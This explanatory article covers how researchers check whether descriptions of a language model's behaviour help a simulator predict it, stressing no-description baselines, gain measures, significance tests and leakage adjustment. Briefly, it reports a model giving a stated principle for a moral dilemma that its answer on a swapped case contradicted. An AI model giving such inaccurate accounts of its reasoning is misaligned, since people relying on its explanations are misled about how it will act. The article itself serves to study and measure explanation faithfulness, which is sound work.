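# Baselines that separate what a behaviour description says from what the simulator already knows

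## How can a simulator predict a model well without learning anything from its description?

A behaviour description says how a language model behaves, such as which requests it refuses, which loan applicants it turns down, or how it answers a moral dilemma. Auditors and developers want these descriptions because nobody can run a model on every input it will receive. A description can read well and still be wrong, so researchers often check it by giving it to a second language model, asking that model to predict the first model's outputs on new inputs, and counting how many predictions are correct. They call a model simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs.

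In early studies, the observers were people. But human studies are slow and costly, and some projects are far too large for them. For example, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* released automatically written and scored descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. So a language model now often does the predicting. It has broad knowledge of lending, medicine, ethics and how AI models tend to behave, so it can predict many outputs correctly without using the description.

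### The scoring procedure

The target model is the model whose behaviour is described; papers also call it the task model or reference model. The simulator is the language model that reads the description and predicts the target model's behaviour. Some papers call it the predictor, judge or scorer. Most papers call the description an explanation.

Scoring takes four steps. The first is to run the target on a set of inputs and record the outputs. The inputs may come from a fixed dataset, or the describer may pick them one at a time, as the automated interpreters do in *FIND* (2023), a benchmark that tests how well such interpreters describe an unknown function after probing it.

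The next step is writing the description. A person can do this, or another language model that has read the recorded inputs and outputs, or the target itself. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a model to describe in two or three sentences how it handles a category of request, such as requests that involve discrimination. The description had to include what the model would refuse to generate, what it would generate, and under which conditions. Other descriptions cover only one decision and similar cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had each target answer a question, such as one about a patient's risk of heart disease, and explain its answer. The explanation then had to help predict the target's answer about a similar patient whose record differed in at most two features.

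The simulator then receives the description and a set of held-out inputs, which were not used to write the description. It predicts the target's output for each input without access to the target. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for methods of explaining language models, makes the held-out inputs harder by building some test questions from phrases that appear in none of the training questions. A simulator that only interpolated between answers it had already seen would do badly on those questions.

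The last step compares the predictions with the target's real outputs, and the agreement between them is the fidelity score. In the simplest case, the score is accuracy, the share of held-out inputs x on which s(x, d) = f(x), where f(x) is the target's output and s(x, d) is the simulator's prediction after reading description d. The score does not depend on whether the target's output is correct. If the target approves an applicant whom any sensible lender would refuse, the simulator is scored as right for predicting approval. Where the outputs are numbers, researchers use a correlation instead. Where they are probabilities, researchers can use log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the simulator gave to the target's actual output, which penalises a confident wrong prediction far more than a hesitant one.

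### Whole models and single units

A description may cover a whole model or one unit inside it, such as a neuron. A neuron is one of a network's many small computing elements, and it takes a numerical value, its activation, at every token (a word or piece of a word) the network reads. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe, so researchers also work with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large set of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) examines autoencoders with up to 131,000 features, fewer than 60 of which are active at once.

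The scoring procedure changes little when the target is a unit and the output is its activation. Paulo and colleagues collected activations over a sample of ten million tokens, showed a language model 40 short excerpts on which a feature was active, and had it describe the pattern. They also summarise an older method for neurons, in which GPT-4 wrote the description, then read it and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations.

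Some variants need less compute and give the simulator a simpler task. In *detection*, the simulator judges only whether a passage as a whole activates the unit. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the unit. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports both on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

According to Paulo and colleagues, the passages that activate a feature make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text. On an ordinary sample of text, a simulator that always predicted "inactive" would therefore be more than 99.99% accurate with no description at all. Scoring by correlation avoids this problem because a constant prediction earns no credit, and a detection test can avoid it because the researcher chooses the proportion of activating passages. Whole models have the same problem in a less obvious form, and changing the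 scoring measure does not remove it.

### The simulator prior

Most target models give sensible answers to familiar tasks, and a simulator can too. If the simulator ignores the description, answers the question itself and reports that answer as its prediction, the prediction will often match the target's answer.

The simulator prior is what the simulator would predict without any description. It comes partly from world knowledge and partly from the test prompt, which usually states the task and names the possible answers, and sometimes includes examples of the target's earlier outputs. In Mayne and colleagues' set-up, the prompt includes the target's answer to the original question even when the researchers withhold the explanation. The simulator can reasonably guess that the target will give the same answer again, since the new question differs from the original in only a feature or two.

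A simulator can often predict a target's answers by giving its own. Suppose every case in a yes-or-no task has a conventional answer, the one most competent judges would give. The target gives that answer in a share *a* of cases, and the simulator, answering for itself, gives it in a share *b*. The two agree when both follow convention or both depart from it. If their departures are unrelated, they agree in a share *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of cases, which is 78% when *a* and *b* are both 87.5%.

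Departures are probably related in practice, which raises the figure. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random choice would give a third. More accurate models had more similar errors. A yes-or-no task has only one wrong answer, so agreement depends on whether the two models go wrong on the same cases. If their departures coincided completely, the simulator in the example above would match the target on every case.

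Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) identified this problem in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, when simulators were much weaker than today's. They noted that a simulator can succeed for two reasons unrelated to the quality of an explanation. It can use its prior to guess the output from the input alone, or the explanation can give the output away. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that, in the settings they tested, priors about the task account for most of what simulators predict, and explanations change the predictions only slightly.

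Mills and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the target answers calculus questions, usually correctly, and the "explanation" of its behaviour is a short calculus lesson. The lesson might well raise the simulator's score, because a simulator that is better at calculus gives more of the answers that the target gives. But someone could write the lesson without ever looking at the target. Mills and colleagues therefore used only questions without an objectively correct answer. This weakens the simulator's prior but cannot remove it, because models share habits as well as knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour better than its own account of itself did.

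### An example: the loan-screening model

In an invented example, a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. The model reads a short profile of each applicant's income, debts, employment and payment history, and answers yes or no. An analyst studies some of its past decisions and writes a description of how it decides. A simulator then reads the description and predicts the model's answers on 200 held-out applications.

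The analyst also runs the same simulator on the same 200 applications under three other conditions, each of which is a baseline:

- The **prior-only baseline** removes the description and leaves the rest of the prompt as it was, to find out how many answers the simulator would have matched anyway.
- The **shuffled-description baseline** replaces the description with ones written for other models, to find out whether it matters that the description belongs to this target.
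- The **generic-description baseline** uses a text that would fit most loan-screening models, to find out whether the real description contains anything particular to this one.

| Description in the prompt | Matches out of 200 | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| Real description | 168 | 84% |
| None (prior-only) | 156 | 78% |
| Written for other models (shuffled, average) | 154 | 77% |
| Generic | 164 | 82% |

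The real description raised the number of applications the simulator matched by 12, from 156 to 168. An analyst who ran only the test with that description would report "84% fidelity". A reader would probably compare this with the 50% of a coin toss and credit the description with the whole difference, which is 68 applications.

Even those 12 applications do not all depend on what the analyst found. Suppose the generic text includes the remark that loan-screening models tend to refuse in doubtful cases. A simulator that was too lenient on its own would become stricter after reading it and match more often, much as the calculus lesson helps with the calculus model. The generic text accounts for eight of the 12. The real description produces four more matches than the generic text, a difference that could easily be luck in a sample of 200.

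In the shuffled condition, the simulator predicts slightly worse with descriptions of other models than with no description, presumably because it sometimes applies a rule that the bank's model does not follow. This result rules out the explanation that any description would help, perhaps because a longer or more detailed prompt makes the simulator more careful.

The 84% alone doesn't show any of this. If the bank's model had followed an unusual policy, so that the simulator matched only 104 applications without a description, the same 168 matches with one would mean that the description had supplied a great deal. Exactly what the baseline prompt contains determines how to calculate a gain from such differences and how to allow for the limited room above a high baseline.

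### False, redundant and informative descriptions

Whether a description is true of the target is a separate question from whether reading it improves a simulator's predictions. Suppose the bank's model weighs income and debt much as any lender would, except that it rejects everyone who has held their current job for less than a year.

"The model refuses applicants without a university degree" is then false. A simulator that follows it will predict refusals that don't happen, and its score should drop below the 156 it reaches alone. Mayne and colleagues report a real case of this kind. GPT-5.2, given a dilemma about a car and two groups of pedestrians, chose to continue straight ahead and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the pedestrians' genders were swapped, it chose to swerve. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would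 continue straight again.

The description "The model approves applicants who look able to repay" is true but hardly changes the simulator's predictions, because the simulator already predicted this behaviour without it. Pres and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a model to make its self-descriptions and its behaviour agree. The model often drifted towards reporting that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. This may have been accurate by the model's own interpretation of "safe", but it doesn't help predict which requests the model will refuse.

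The description "The model refuses anyone with less than a year in their current job, whatever their income" is true, and it is informative because few simulators would guess it. It raises the score if the held-out applications include enough such people and the simulator applies the rule.

Reading a description is a poor way to tell these cases apart. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested each of GPT-4's neuron descriptions as a literal claim that the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to some concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares kinds of explanation by how much they help a simulator, and similarly warns that a fluent explanation does not necessarily help.

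Mayne and colleagues distinguish the three cases by comparing the score with a baseline without the explanation. If the score rises, the explanation carries predictive information; if it stays the same, the explanation brings no predictive benefit; and if it falls, the explanation actively misleads. This works as a rule of thumb, but a rise does not prove a description true. "The model refuses applicants under 25" is false of the bank's model, yet it would probably raise the score, since young applicants are more likely to be new in their jobs. It would fail on a batch of applications from 22-year-olds with three years in the same post. OpenAI similarly warns that its neuron descriptions may capture only a correlation and could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text even when they score well.

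Whether a description is redundant also depends on the simulator. A weak model with little knowledge of lending might predict considerably better when told that the bank favours applicants who can repay, while a stronger model would gain nothing from the same sentence. Mayne and colleagues average over five simulators so that their results do not depend on the prior knowledge of any one of them.

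## How should the no-description baseline be built, and how is the gain computed?

A gain is the difference between the scores with and without the description, so it depends equally on both runs. Before 2020, evaluations of explanations generally left out the run without an explanation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five ways of explaining a classifier to human participants, and compared the participants' predictions with a baseline in which they saw the same examples without explanations. "No prior evaluation includes this control," they wrote. Researchers in natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, already used a related check called the hypothesis-only baseline. It gives a classifier only the second sentence, and the classifier often still scores well above chance.

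The participants were 32 undergraduates, and the classifiers judged film reviews or predicted incomes from census records. In one of the two tests, each participant studied 16 inputs with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. The participant then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. Without explanations, participants averaged 63% accuracy on reviews and 71% on census records, where guessing would give 50%. On the census records, LIME, which explains a prediction by listing the features that pushed it up or down, added 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 points either way. On the reviews, none of the five explanation methods changed accuracy by as much as 4 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

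Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants always made the predictions with explanations second, so practice may have helped too. Practice does not affect a language model that starts each prompt afresh, but the experimenter still has to decide what the prompt without the description should contain.

### What to withhold

In the loan example, the simulator's prompt might contain the description, a few past applications with the bank model's decisions, some background about the applicants, the task, and the two possible answers. An analyst can build the baseline by removing only the description or other parts of the prompt as well.

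| Withheld from the baseline | Still in the prompt | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|
| The description only | Past decisions, background, task, label names | What the description adds to the past decisions |
| The description and the past decisions | Background, task, label names | What the description and the decisions add together |
| Everything but the task and label names | Task, label names | The value of everything the simulator learned about this target and its data |

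The strict prior-only baseline removes only the description, and it can be hard to beat. Mills and colleagues left ten questions in the prompt, chosen for their similarity to the test question, each with the target's probability of answering yes. A true description may add nothing to these examples. For example, if several past applicants had held their jobs for less than a year and the bank's model refused them all, a simulator might work out the job rule without the description.

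Removing the target's past decisions along with the description can change which target seems to explain itself best. Mayne and colleagues normally used a baseline that keeps the target's answer to the original question. With that baseline, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had the lowest gain of their 18 targets. They then tried a baseline that showed only the new question on the six Qwen 3 models, and Qwen3-0.6B had the highest gain of the six. It gave the same answer to almost every question, which the simulators would not have guessed but could largely learn from seeing a single answer. The gain over the second baseline therefore included information that came from the answer printed beside the explanation, not from the explanation itself.

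To measure how much a description helps someone who has no past decisions to look at, an analyst should remove past decisions from both prompts, so that the prompts still differ only in the description. Poché and colleagues use one baseline without past decisions and one with them. The first contains only the task description and the class names, and the second adds example inputs with the target's predictions. They compare each type of explanation prompt with the matching baseline.

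The bare version, with only the task and label names, comes closest to measuring what the simulator's world knowledge contributes. It must also leave out background facts, which a simulator can use without learning anything about the target. For example, one of Mayne and colleagues' prompts, on breast cancer recurrence, includes the fact that 70% of patients in the study had no recurrence.

Removing the description carelessly can also make the baseline too weak. If the prompt still tells the simulator to follow a description that is no longer there, the simulator may do worse than it would with a prompt written for the baseline. Hase and colleagues found a similar problem in simulators they trained for the task. A simulator that always had explanations during training came to rely on them, so it did worse on the input alone than a model trained only on inputs, which would have made the gain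 too large. They fixed this by randomly hiding either the input or the explanation during training.

### Cheap guesses to run alongside

Two further baselines take almost no work. One always predicts the target's most common output. If the bank's model approves 124 of the 200 applications, predicting approval every time scores 62%, which is a better reference point than the 50% of a coin toss.

A simulator without a description can do worse than a constant guess. To check that GPT-4 could use a good description, Mills and colleagues invented a target whose answers came from a simple formula with five inputs. They scored predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones and is zero for a perfect match. With examples but no description, GPT-4 scored 0.54, worse than the 0.41 from always predicting the average probability. A vague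 but true description brought GPT-4 to 0.30, an improvement of 0.24 on its own baseline but only 0.11 on the constant guess. Anyone who reports the improvement on the no-description baseline should also report the improvement on the constant guess.

The other baseline that takes little work is the simulator's own answer to the task. The analyst asks the simulator whether it would approve each applicant, without mentioning the bank's model, and counts how many answers match that model's decisions. If this gives 152 matches, against 156 for the prior-only prompt, the simulator was probably doing little more than giving its own answers when asked to predict the model's.

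Where the task has correct answers, the choice of test items can make this strategy less effective. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifier outputs, so a participant who always gave the true label would score 50%. Poché and colleagues balanced their items too, but their simulator still scored above 70% on several datasets with the barest prompt. Matching every correct output would earn it only 50 points, so it must also have reproduced at least 40% of the target's mistakes to earn the other 20. The simulator's answers evidently matched the target's more often than the correct answers did.

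When the prompt shows the target's answer to a nearly identical question, another obvious guess is to copy that answer. Mayne and colleagues' five simulators copied too rarely. In cases where the target's answer stayed the same, they predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. The explanations did correct errors, as Mayne and colleagues say, but an instruction to predict changes less readily might have corrected some of them too.

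### Gain and normalised gain

Write A(d) for the fidelity score with description d, and A(0) for the score under the chosen baseline. Then

gain = A(d) − A(0)

normalised gain = (A(d) − A(0)) / (1 − A(0))

For the loan model, the gain over the prior-only baseline is 0.84 − 0.78, or 6 percentage points. The baseline left 22 points to gain, so the normalised gain is 6/22, or 27%. The simulator got 44 applications wrong without the description and 32 with it, a net reduction of 27%.

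Mayne and colleagues published the second formula as Normalized Simulatability Gain. It reaches 1 when the description makes every prediction correct, and it accounts for a simulator at 95% having only 5 points left to gain. But it has no lower limit, and it becomes unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect. At the loan model's baseline of 156 matches out of 200, one extra match raises the normalised gain by 2.3 percentage points. At a baseline of 196, one extra match raises it by 25 points, and a description that makes four correct predictions wrong scores −100%. At a perfect baseline, the formula divides by zero. The plain gain changes by half a percentage point per match at any baseline.

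This matters when someone averages over datasets. Take two datasets of equal size. On the first, a description raises the score from 50% to 60%, a normalised gain of 20%. On the second, it lowers the score from 98% to 96%, a normalised gain of −100%. The two gains average −40%. If the accuracies are averaged first, the score rises from 74% to 78%, a normalised gain of 15%. Averaging the accuracies first is usually safer, and Mayne and colleagues do this across their simulators.

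The formula also treats 100% as the perfect score, which may be impossible to reach because many language models choose their outputs partly at random. If the bank's model approves a certain applicant in 70% of runs, no simulator can correctly predict its decision on that applicant more than 70% of the time on average. Suppose this is true of 40 of the 200 applications, and the model is consistent on the rest. The best possible simulator would then average 160 + 28 = 188 matches, a ceiling of 94%. That ceiling is 16 points above the baseline, so the 6-point gain would be 6/16, or 38%, of the largest gain any description could achieve.

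Mayne and colleagues estimated this ceiling for two targets by running each one repeatedly and calculating the normalised gain of a hypothetical predictor that always chose the target's most frequent answer. The ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were almost the same, at 35.6% and 34.9%, but they were about 46% and 38% of the respective ceilings. Randomness in the target therefore explains some of the shortfall but, as Mayne and colleagues conclude, not most of it.

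### Fixed and spoiled predictions

The gain of 12 applications is a net figure. For example, the description could have corrected 22 of the simulator's predictions and made 10 correct ones wrong.

| | Right with description | Wrong with description |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without description** | 146 | 10 |
| **Wrong without description** | 22 | 22 |

Because both runs used the same applications, the analyst can apply McNemar's test, which uses only the 32 predictions whose correctness changed. If the description made no difference on average, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a spoil, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10, in either direction, is 0.050. A common approximation divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum, which gives 12²/32 = 4.5 and a probability of 0.034. The result is close to the conventional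 5% threshold, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 0.5 to 11.5 points.

Treating the two runs as if they had used different applications would give a probability of about 0.13, because that comparison ignores the fact that the description changed nothing on 168 applications. Reporting the fixed and spoiled counts also gives readers more information than the gain alone. The gain would still be 6 points with 12 fixed and none spoiled, or with 40 fixed and 28 spoiled, but the probability would be 0.0005 in the first case and about 0.18 in the second. In the second case, the description would change the simulator's answer on about a third of the applications, often for the worse. An analyst would then want to read the 28 spoiled cases, since a false rule in the description might account for many of them.

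McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent, but items in a test set often are not. Mills and colleagues, for example, generated 50 test questions from each template, and a description that helps with one question probably helps with others from the same template. The analyst can instead resample whole groups of items and recompute the gain each time, which is called the block or cluster bootstrap. Hase and Bansal resampled both participants and items for this reason.

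### Gain in bits

Accuracy ignores changes in the simulator's confidence. If the simulator gives refusal a probability of 0.6 without the description and 0.9 with it, and the bank's model refuses, both predictions are right and the gain in accuracy is zero. A measure based on log-loss registers the difference:

gain in bits = the mean, over test items, of log₂ p(y | x, d) − log₂ p(y | x)

The simulator gives the target's actual output y a probability of p(y | x, d) after reading the input x and the description d, and p(y | x) after reading the input alone. For this applicant the gain is log₂(0.9/0.6), or 0.58 bits. A description that made the simulator confident and wrong, lowering its probability for the true output from 0.8 to 0.1, would give a gain of −3 bits and cancel about five gains of 0.58 bits. A single probability of zero for an output that occurred would make the average infinitely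 bad, so analysts need to set a minimum probability in advance.

Mills and colleagues' divergence scores can be read in the same way. Each is an average log-loss minus a term that depends only on the target, and that term cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The improvement from 0.54 to 0.30 is therefore a log-loss gain of 0.24, or about 0.35 bits if the logarithms are natural. Randomness in the target's outputs does not limit these scores as it limits accuracy, because they compare the simulator's probabilities with the target's own probabilities rather than with a single output. So a simulator that correctly predicts a 70% chance of approval gets a perfect score.

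The drawback of measuring the gain in bits is that the simulator's probabilities need to be well calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right. Hase and colleagues counted right and wrong predictions instead because their simulator's raw probabilities were badly calibrated. A description that only made a simulator less overconfident would increase the measured gain without containing any information about the target.

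### When subtracting the baseline changes a ranking

If an analyst compares several descriptions of one target using the same simulator, items and baseline run, subtracting the baseline cannot change their order. Subtraction takes the same number from every score, and normalising then divides every result by the same positive number. A separate baseline run for each description would add random differences that could reorder close scores. The gain shows whether the best description beats an empty prompt, and by how much.

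Comparisons across targets are another matter, because each target has its own baseline. These figures come from Mayne and colleagues' results, averaged over five simulators:

| Target | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% |
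| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 scores marginally higher with explanations than Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. But the simulators could already predict more of Claude's answers without explanations, and Gemma's explanations added considerably more. The order of the two Gemini models depends on the formula, with Pro having the larger gain and Flash the larger normalised gain, although the differences are well within the margin of error. Comparisons between datasets can reverse in the same way, because simulators may score high on an easy dataset even without a description, which then has little to add.

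The simulator has to stay the same as well. Among Mayne and colleagues' simulators, Qwen3-32B had the lowest baseline, 65.0%, and gained 11.9 points from explanations. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, 79.4%, and gained 4.8. Two research groups could publish very different gains for equally good descriptions because one used a stronger simulator.

### Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability

Subtracting a baseline does not correct for explanations that reveal the output. "I chose exhaustion because running too hard makes people exhausted" lets anyone predict the answer, even if that isn't the real reason. The problem is acute when the explanation is about the same item the simulator has to predict, as in Hase and colleagues' work later in 2020.

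They drew a causal diagram in which three things affect whether the simulator is right: the input, the meaning of the explanation, and whether the explanation leaks the output. To isolate the effect of the meaning, they measured the gain over the input alone and held leakage fixed. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation without seeing the input. For each item, the effect of the explanation is 1 if it fixed the prediction, −1 if it spoiled it, and 0 otherwise. The score, known as LAS, is then

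LAS₀ = the mean effect over non-leaking items

LAS₁ = the mean effect over leaking items

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

LAS weights the leaking and non-leaking groups equally, regardless of size. Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise accuracy on their items by 10 points, while the other 100 lower it by 4. The ordinary gain is 8.6 points, but LAS is 3. Unlike subtracting a shared baseline, LAS can change how sets of explanations for the same target rank, because each set divides the items differently.

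Hase and colleagues trained T5, a language model of 220 million parameters, as both target and simulator. They compared human explanations with four ways of generating them, on multiple-choice questions that test common sense and on SNLI, a language inference dataset. On the common-sense questions the results were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Source of the explanations | Simulator accuracy | LAS (points) |
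|---|---|---|
| Humans | 90.1% | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| A model that wrote one for every possible answer before the target chose | 88.5% | 10.3 ± 3.4 |
| A model that wrote one from the question, for the target to read | 82.2% | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
| The target, given its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| The target, from the question alone | 81.1% | −7.1 ± 3.6 |

The explanations with the highest accuracy had a LAS indistinguishable from zero. The contrast was even greater on SNLI, where explanations that the target wrote from the input alone came with an accuracy of 93.7% and a LAS of −15.8. Hase and colleagues attribute this method's negative scores to non-leaking explanations that misled the simulator.

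Leakage is not a fault in itself, since a good reason for an answer usually points to that answer. Human explanations leak an estimated 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and 97% on SNLI. But because leaking and non-leaking items are weighted equally as groups, the roughly 3% of SNLI items that don't leak determine half of the score. The leakage label is also rough, because with three possible answers, a simulator that learned nothing from an explanation would still guess right a third of the time, and the item would count as leaking. When three of the researchers took the simulator's place on 600 items, their judgments of leakage correlated with the model's at 0.53, and the effects they measured on individual items correlated at only 0.29.

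A description of general behaviour, tested on new inputs, cannot leak answers in this way, because its author has not seen the test items. It can still reveal the meaning of hidden labels, so it needs a different control. For explanations of single decisions, LAS shows how misleading an accuracy figure can be, but its exact values should be read with caution. Retraining with other random seeds changed the −15.8 on SNLI to −5.6 and −4.7. Replacing the T5 simulator with RoBERTa-Large changed the score of the human explanations on SNLI from 4.3 to −1.1, with a confidence interval that included zero.

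## What happened to reported scores when studies added a no-description baseline?

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing an explanation of one decision by using it to predict the target's answers to other questions, which avoids most of the leakage problem. Later studies adopted this measure, called counterfactual simulatability, but its main score comes from a single run with the explanation present.

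### Precision without a baseline

The target answers a question and explains its answer. For example, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. Language models then write follow-up questions that the explanation seems to settle, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. The simulator reads the original question, answer and explanation, and infers how the target should answer each follow-up. If the explanation doesn't settle a follow-up, the researchers drop it. The score, called simulation precision, is the share of the remaining follow-ups on which the simulator's inference matches the target's actual answer. GPT-4 said pork belly was not hard to find, so that follow-up counted as a mismatch.

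Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. One was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, with human annotators as the simulator. The other was the Stanford Human Preference dataset, where the target picks the better of two replies to a post, with GPT-4 as the simulator. Precision was 77% to 84% on StrategyQA and 85% to 93% on the preference task, which they considered low for tasks with only two possible answers. The simulators might have scored almost as well without the explanations, so even these figures may overstate how much the explanations helped.

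On StrategyQA, the annotators could often have answered the follow-ups themselves, and they were instructed to fill gaps in the explanations with their own knowledge. The targets answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly. If the follow-ups were about as hard for the targets, a simulator that knew every correct answer and ignored the explanations would have scored about 76%, compared with the average precision of 79.8%.

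This can't account for the preference task, where precision averaged 89.0% even though the targets were right only 66.7% of the time. But GPT-4 was both the simulator and one of the two targets on that task, so its predictions may have reflected its own preferences rather than the explanations. Consistent with this, precision was about 6.5 points higher for GPT-4's explanations than for GPT-3.5's. Human annotators found a similar difference on StrategyQA, though, so GPT-4's explanations may also have been better.

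Dropping the unsettled follow-ups makes the missing baseline harder to estimate. Only about 59% of the StrategyQA follow-ups remained, and these may have been the ones closest to the original question. Such follow-ups are easier to predict from the target's first answer, so a fair baseline would have to use the same set.

Chen and colleagues checked whether precision depends on what the explanation says. They took questions that the target had answered correctly and forced it to justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the simulators were using the explanations. But this check compares real explanations with misleading ones, not with no explanation. If the simulators would have scored 80% without an explanation, the real ones would have added only about 3 points, and the misleading ones would have removed about 42.

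### Four methods that did not beat the control

ALMANACS, a benchmark Mills and colleagues published later in 2023, included a control without explanations. Its yes-or-no questions cover twelve safety-related topics, including hiring decisions, harmful requests, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each topic has 15 templates, which are short scenarios with five blanks and 15 possible phrases for each blank. The 500 training questions per template leave out some of the phrases that appear in the test questions. Mills and colleagues also selected the templates where generalising from the training questions was hardest.

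The targets were two small open models, flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl with 3 billion parameters and vicuna-7b-v1.3 with 7 billion. The simulator was GPT-4. In the control, it saw only the ten similar training questions described earlier, with the target's answers. In the other runs, each of the ten examples also came with an explanation of one of four kinds:

- A **counterfactual** explanation was a similar training question on which the target's probability of yes differed by more than 0.2.
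- A **rationalisation** was the target's own step-by-step account of why it gave its answer.
- An **attention** explanation listed the 25 tokens that received the most attention in the target's final layer.
- An **Integrated Gradients** explanation listed the 25 tokens that mattered most according to a method based on the gradients of the target's output.

Mills and colleagues scored the predictions in three ways. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier. Total variation distance is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual probabilities of yes. Spearman correlation checks only whether the simulator ranks the questions in the same order as the target does. The three measures gave similar results. These are the average divergences, where lower is better:

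| What the prediction was based on | flan-alpaca | vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| The target's average answer, every time | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression on the training questions | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 with ten examples (control) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The same, with counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The same, with rationalisations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The same, with attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The same, with Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

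None of the methods reliably improved on the control. Only the counterfactual explanations of flan-alpaca had a lower average than the control, by 0.01. Those explanations consisted entirely of further examples of the target's behaviour, so GPT-4 saw up to 20 of flan-alpaca's answers instead of ten. A control with 20 ordinary examples would be needed to tell whether the contrast between similar questions helped or whether the extra data alone did.

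Results on individual topics varied more. The clearest success was for flan-alpaca on sycophancy, where counterfactuals reduced the divergence from 0.19 to 0.15. On questions about situational awareness, vicuna's rationalisations raised the divergence from 0.12 to 0.27, which is slightly worse than always guessing the average.

When GPT-4 predicted Flan-alpaca's hiring decisions, its divergence was 0.02 both with and without rationalisations, while always guessing the average gave 0.14. Without the no-rationalisation baseline, a reader would conclude from the gap between 0.14 and 0.02 that the rationalisations explained most of Flan-alpaca's behaviour.

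GPT-4 did use true explanations of the invented target described earlier, so this result probably doesn't mean that it was unable to use explanations. Mills and colleagues also had ten people make predictions on a sample of 375 questions. Overall, none of the four methods made a clear difference for them either, although rationalisations and lists of important tokens helped them with hiring decisions. GPT-4 predicted better than the people on almost every topic, with or without explanations.

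These results are from 2023, and a small model's poor description of itself is weak evidence of how well a more capable model can describe itself. Mayne and colleagues, for example, measured gains of 7 to 11 points for the four newer targets compared above.

### The missing baseline on StrategyQA

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, returned to StrategyQA and added the no-explanation baseline that Chen and colleagues had left out. In the first phase, the simulator sees the original question, the target's answer and a follow-up question, and in the second it also sees the target's explanation. The targets were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each wrote one explanation before its answer, as a chain of thought, and one after it (post hoc).

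Language models wrote three sets of follow-ups. Hong and Roth made four more by editing the original questions. They replaced a key term with a related one, changed a word such as "all" to "some", added a relevant fact, or changed a condition. For example, one original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could stand in for bowling pins, and its follow-up was whether they could if someone had modified them to the size, shape and weight of pins.

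Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers with 61.4% accuracy without explanations and 63.4% with them. Hong and Roth evaluated 100 questions from each of the seven sets, so the gain is about 14 correct predictions out of 700. By McNemar's test, a net gain of 14 is significant at the 5% level only if no more than about 50 predictions switched between right and wrong when explanations were added. Hong and Roth don't report how many switched. Practice may also have contributed to the gain, as in Hase and Bansal's study, because the volunteers made their predictions without explanations first.

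The volunteers' confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that explanations which misrepresent a model's reasoning can give users unjustified confidence. Here, confidence could be unjustified even if the explanations were accurate, since they barely improved the predictions. On two of the seven sets, the volunteers scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Their accuracy was 46% without explanations and 47% with them on the follow-ups written by GPT-4, and 36% and 40% on those with a changed condition.

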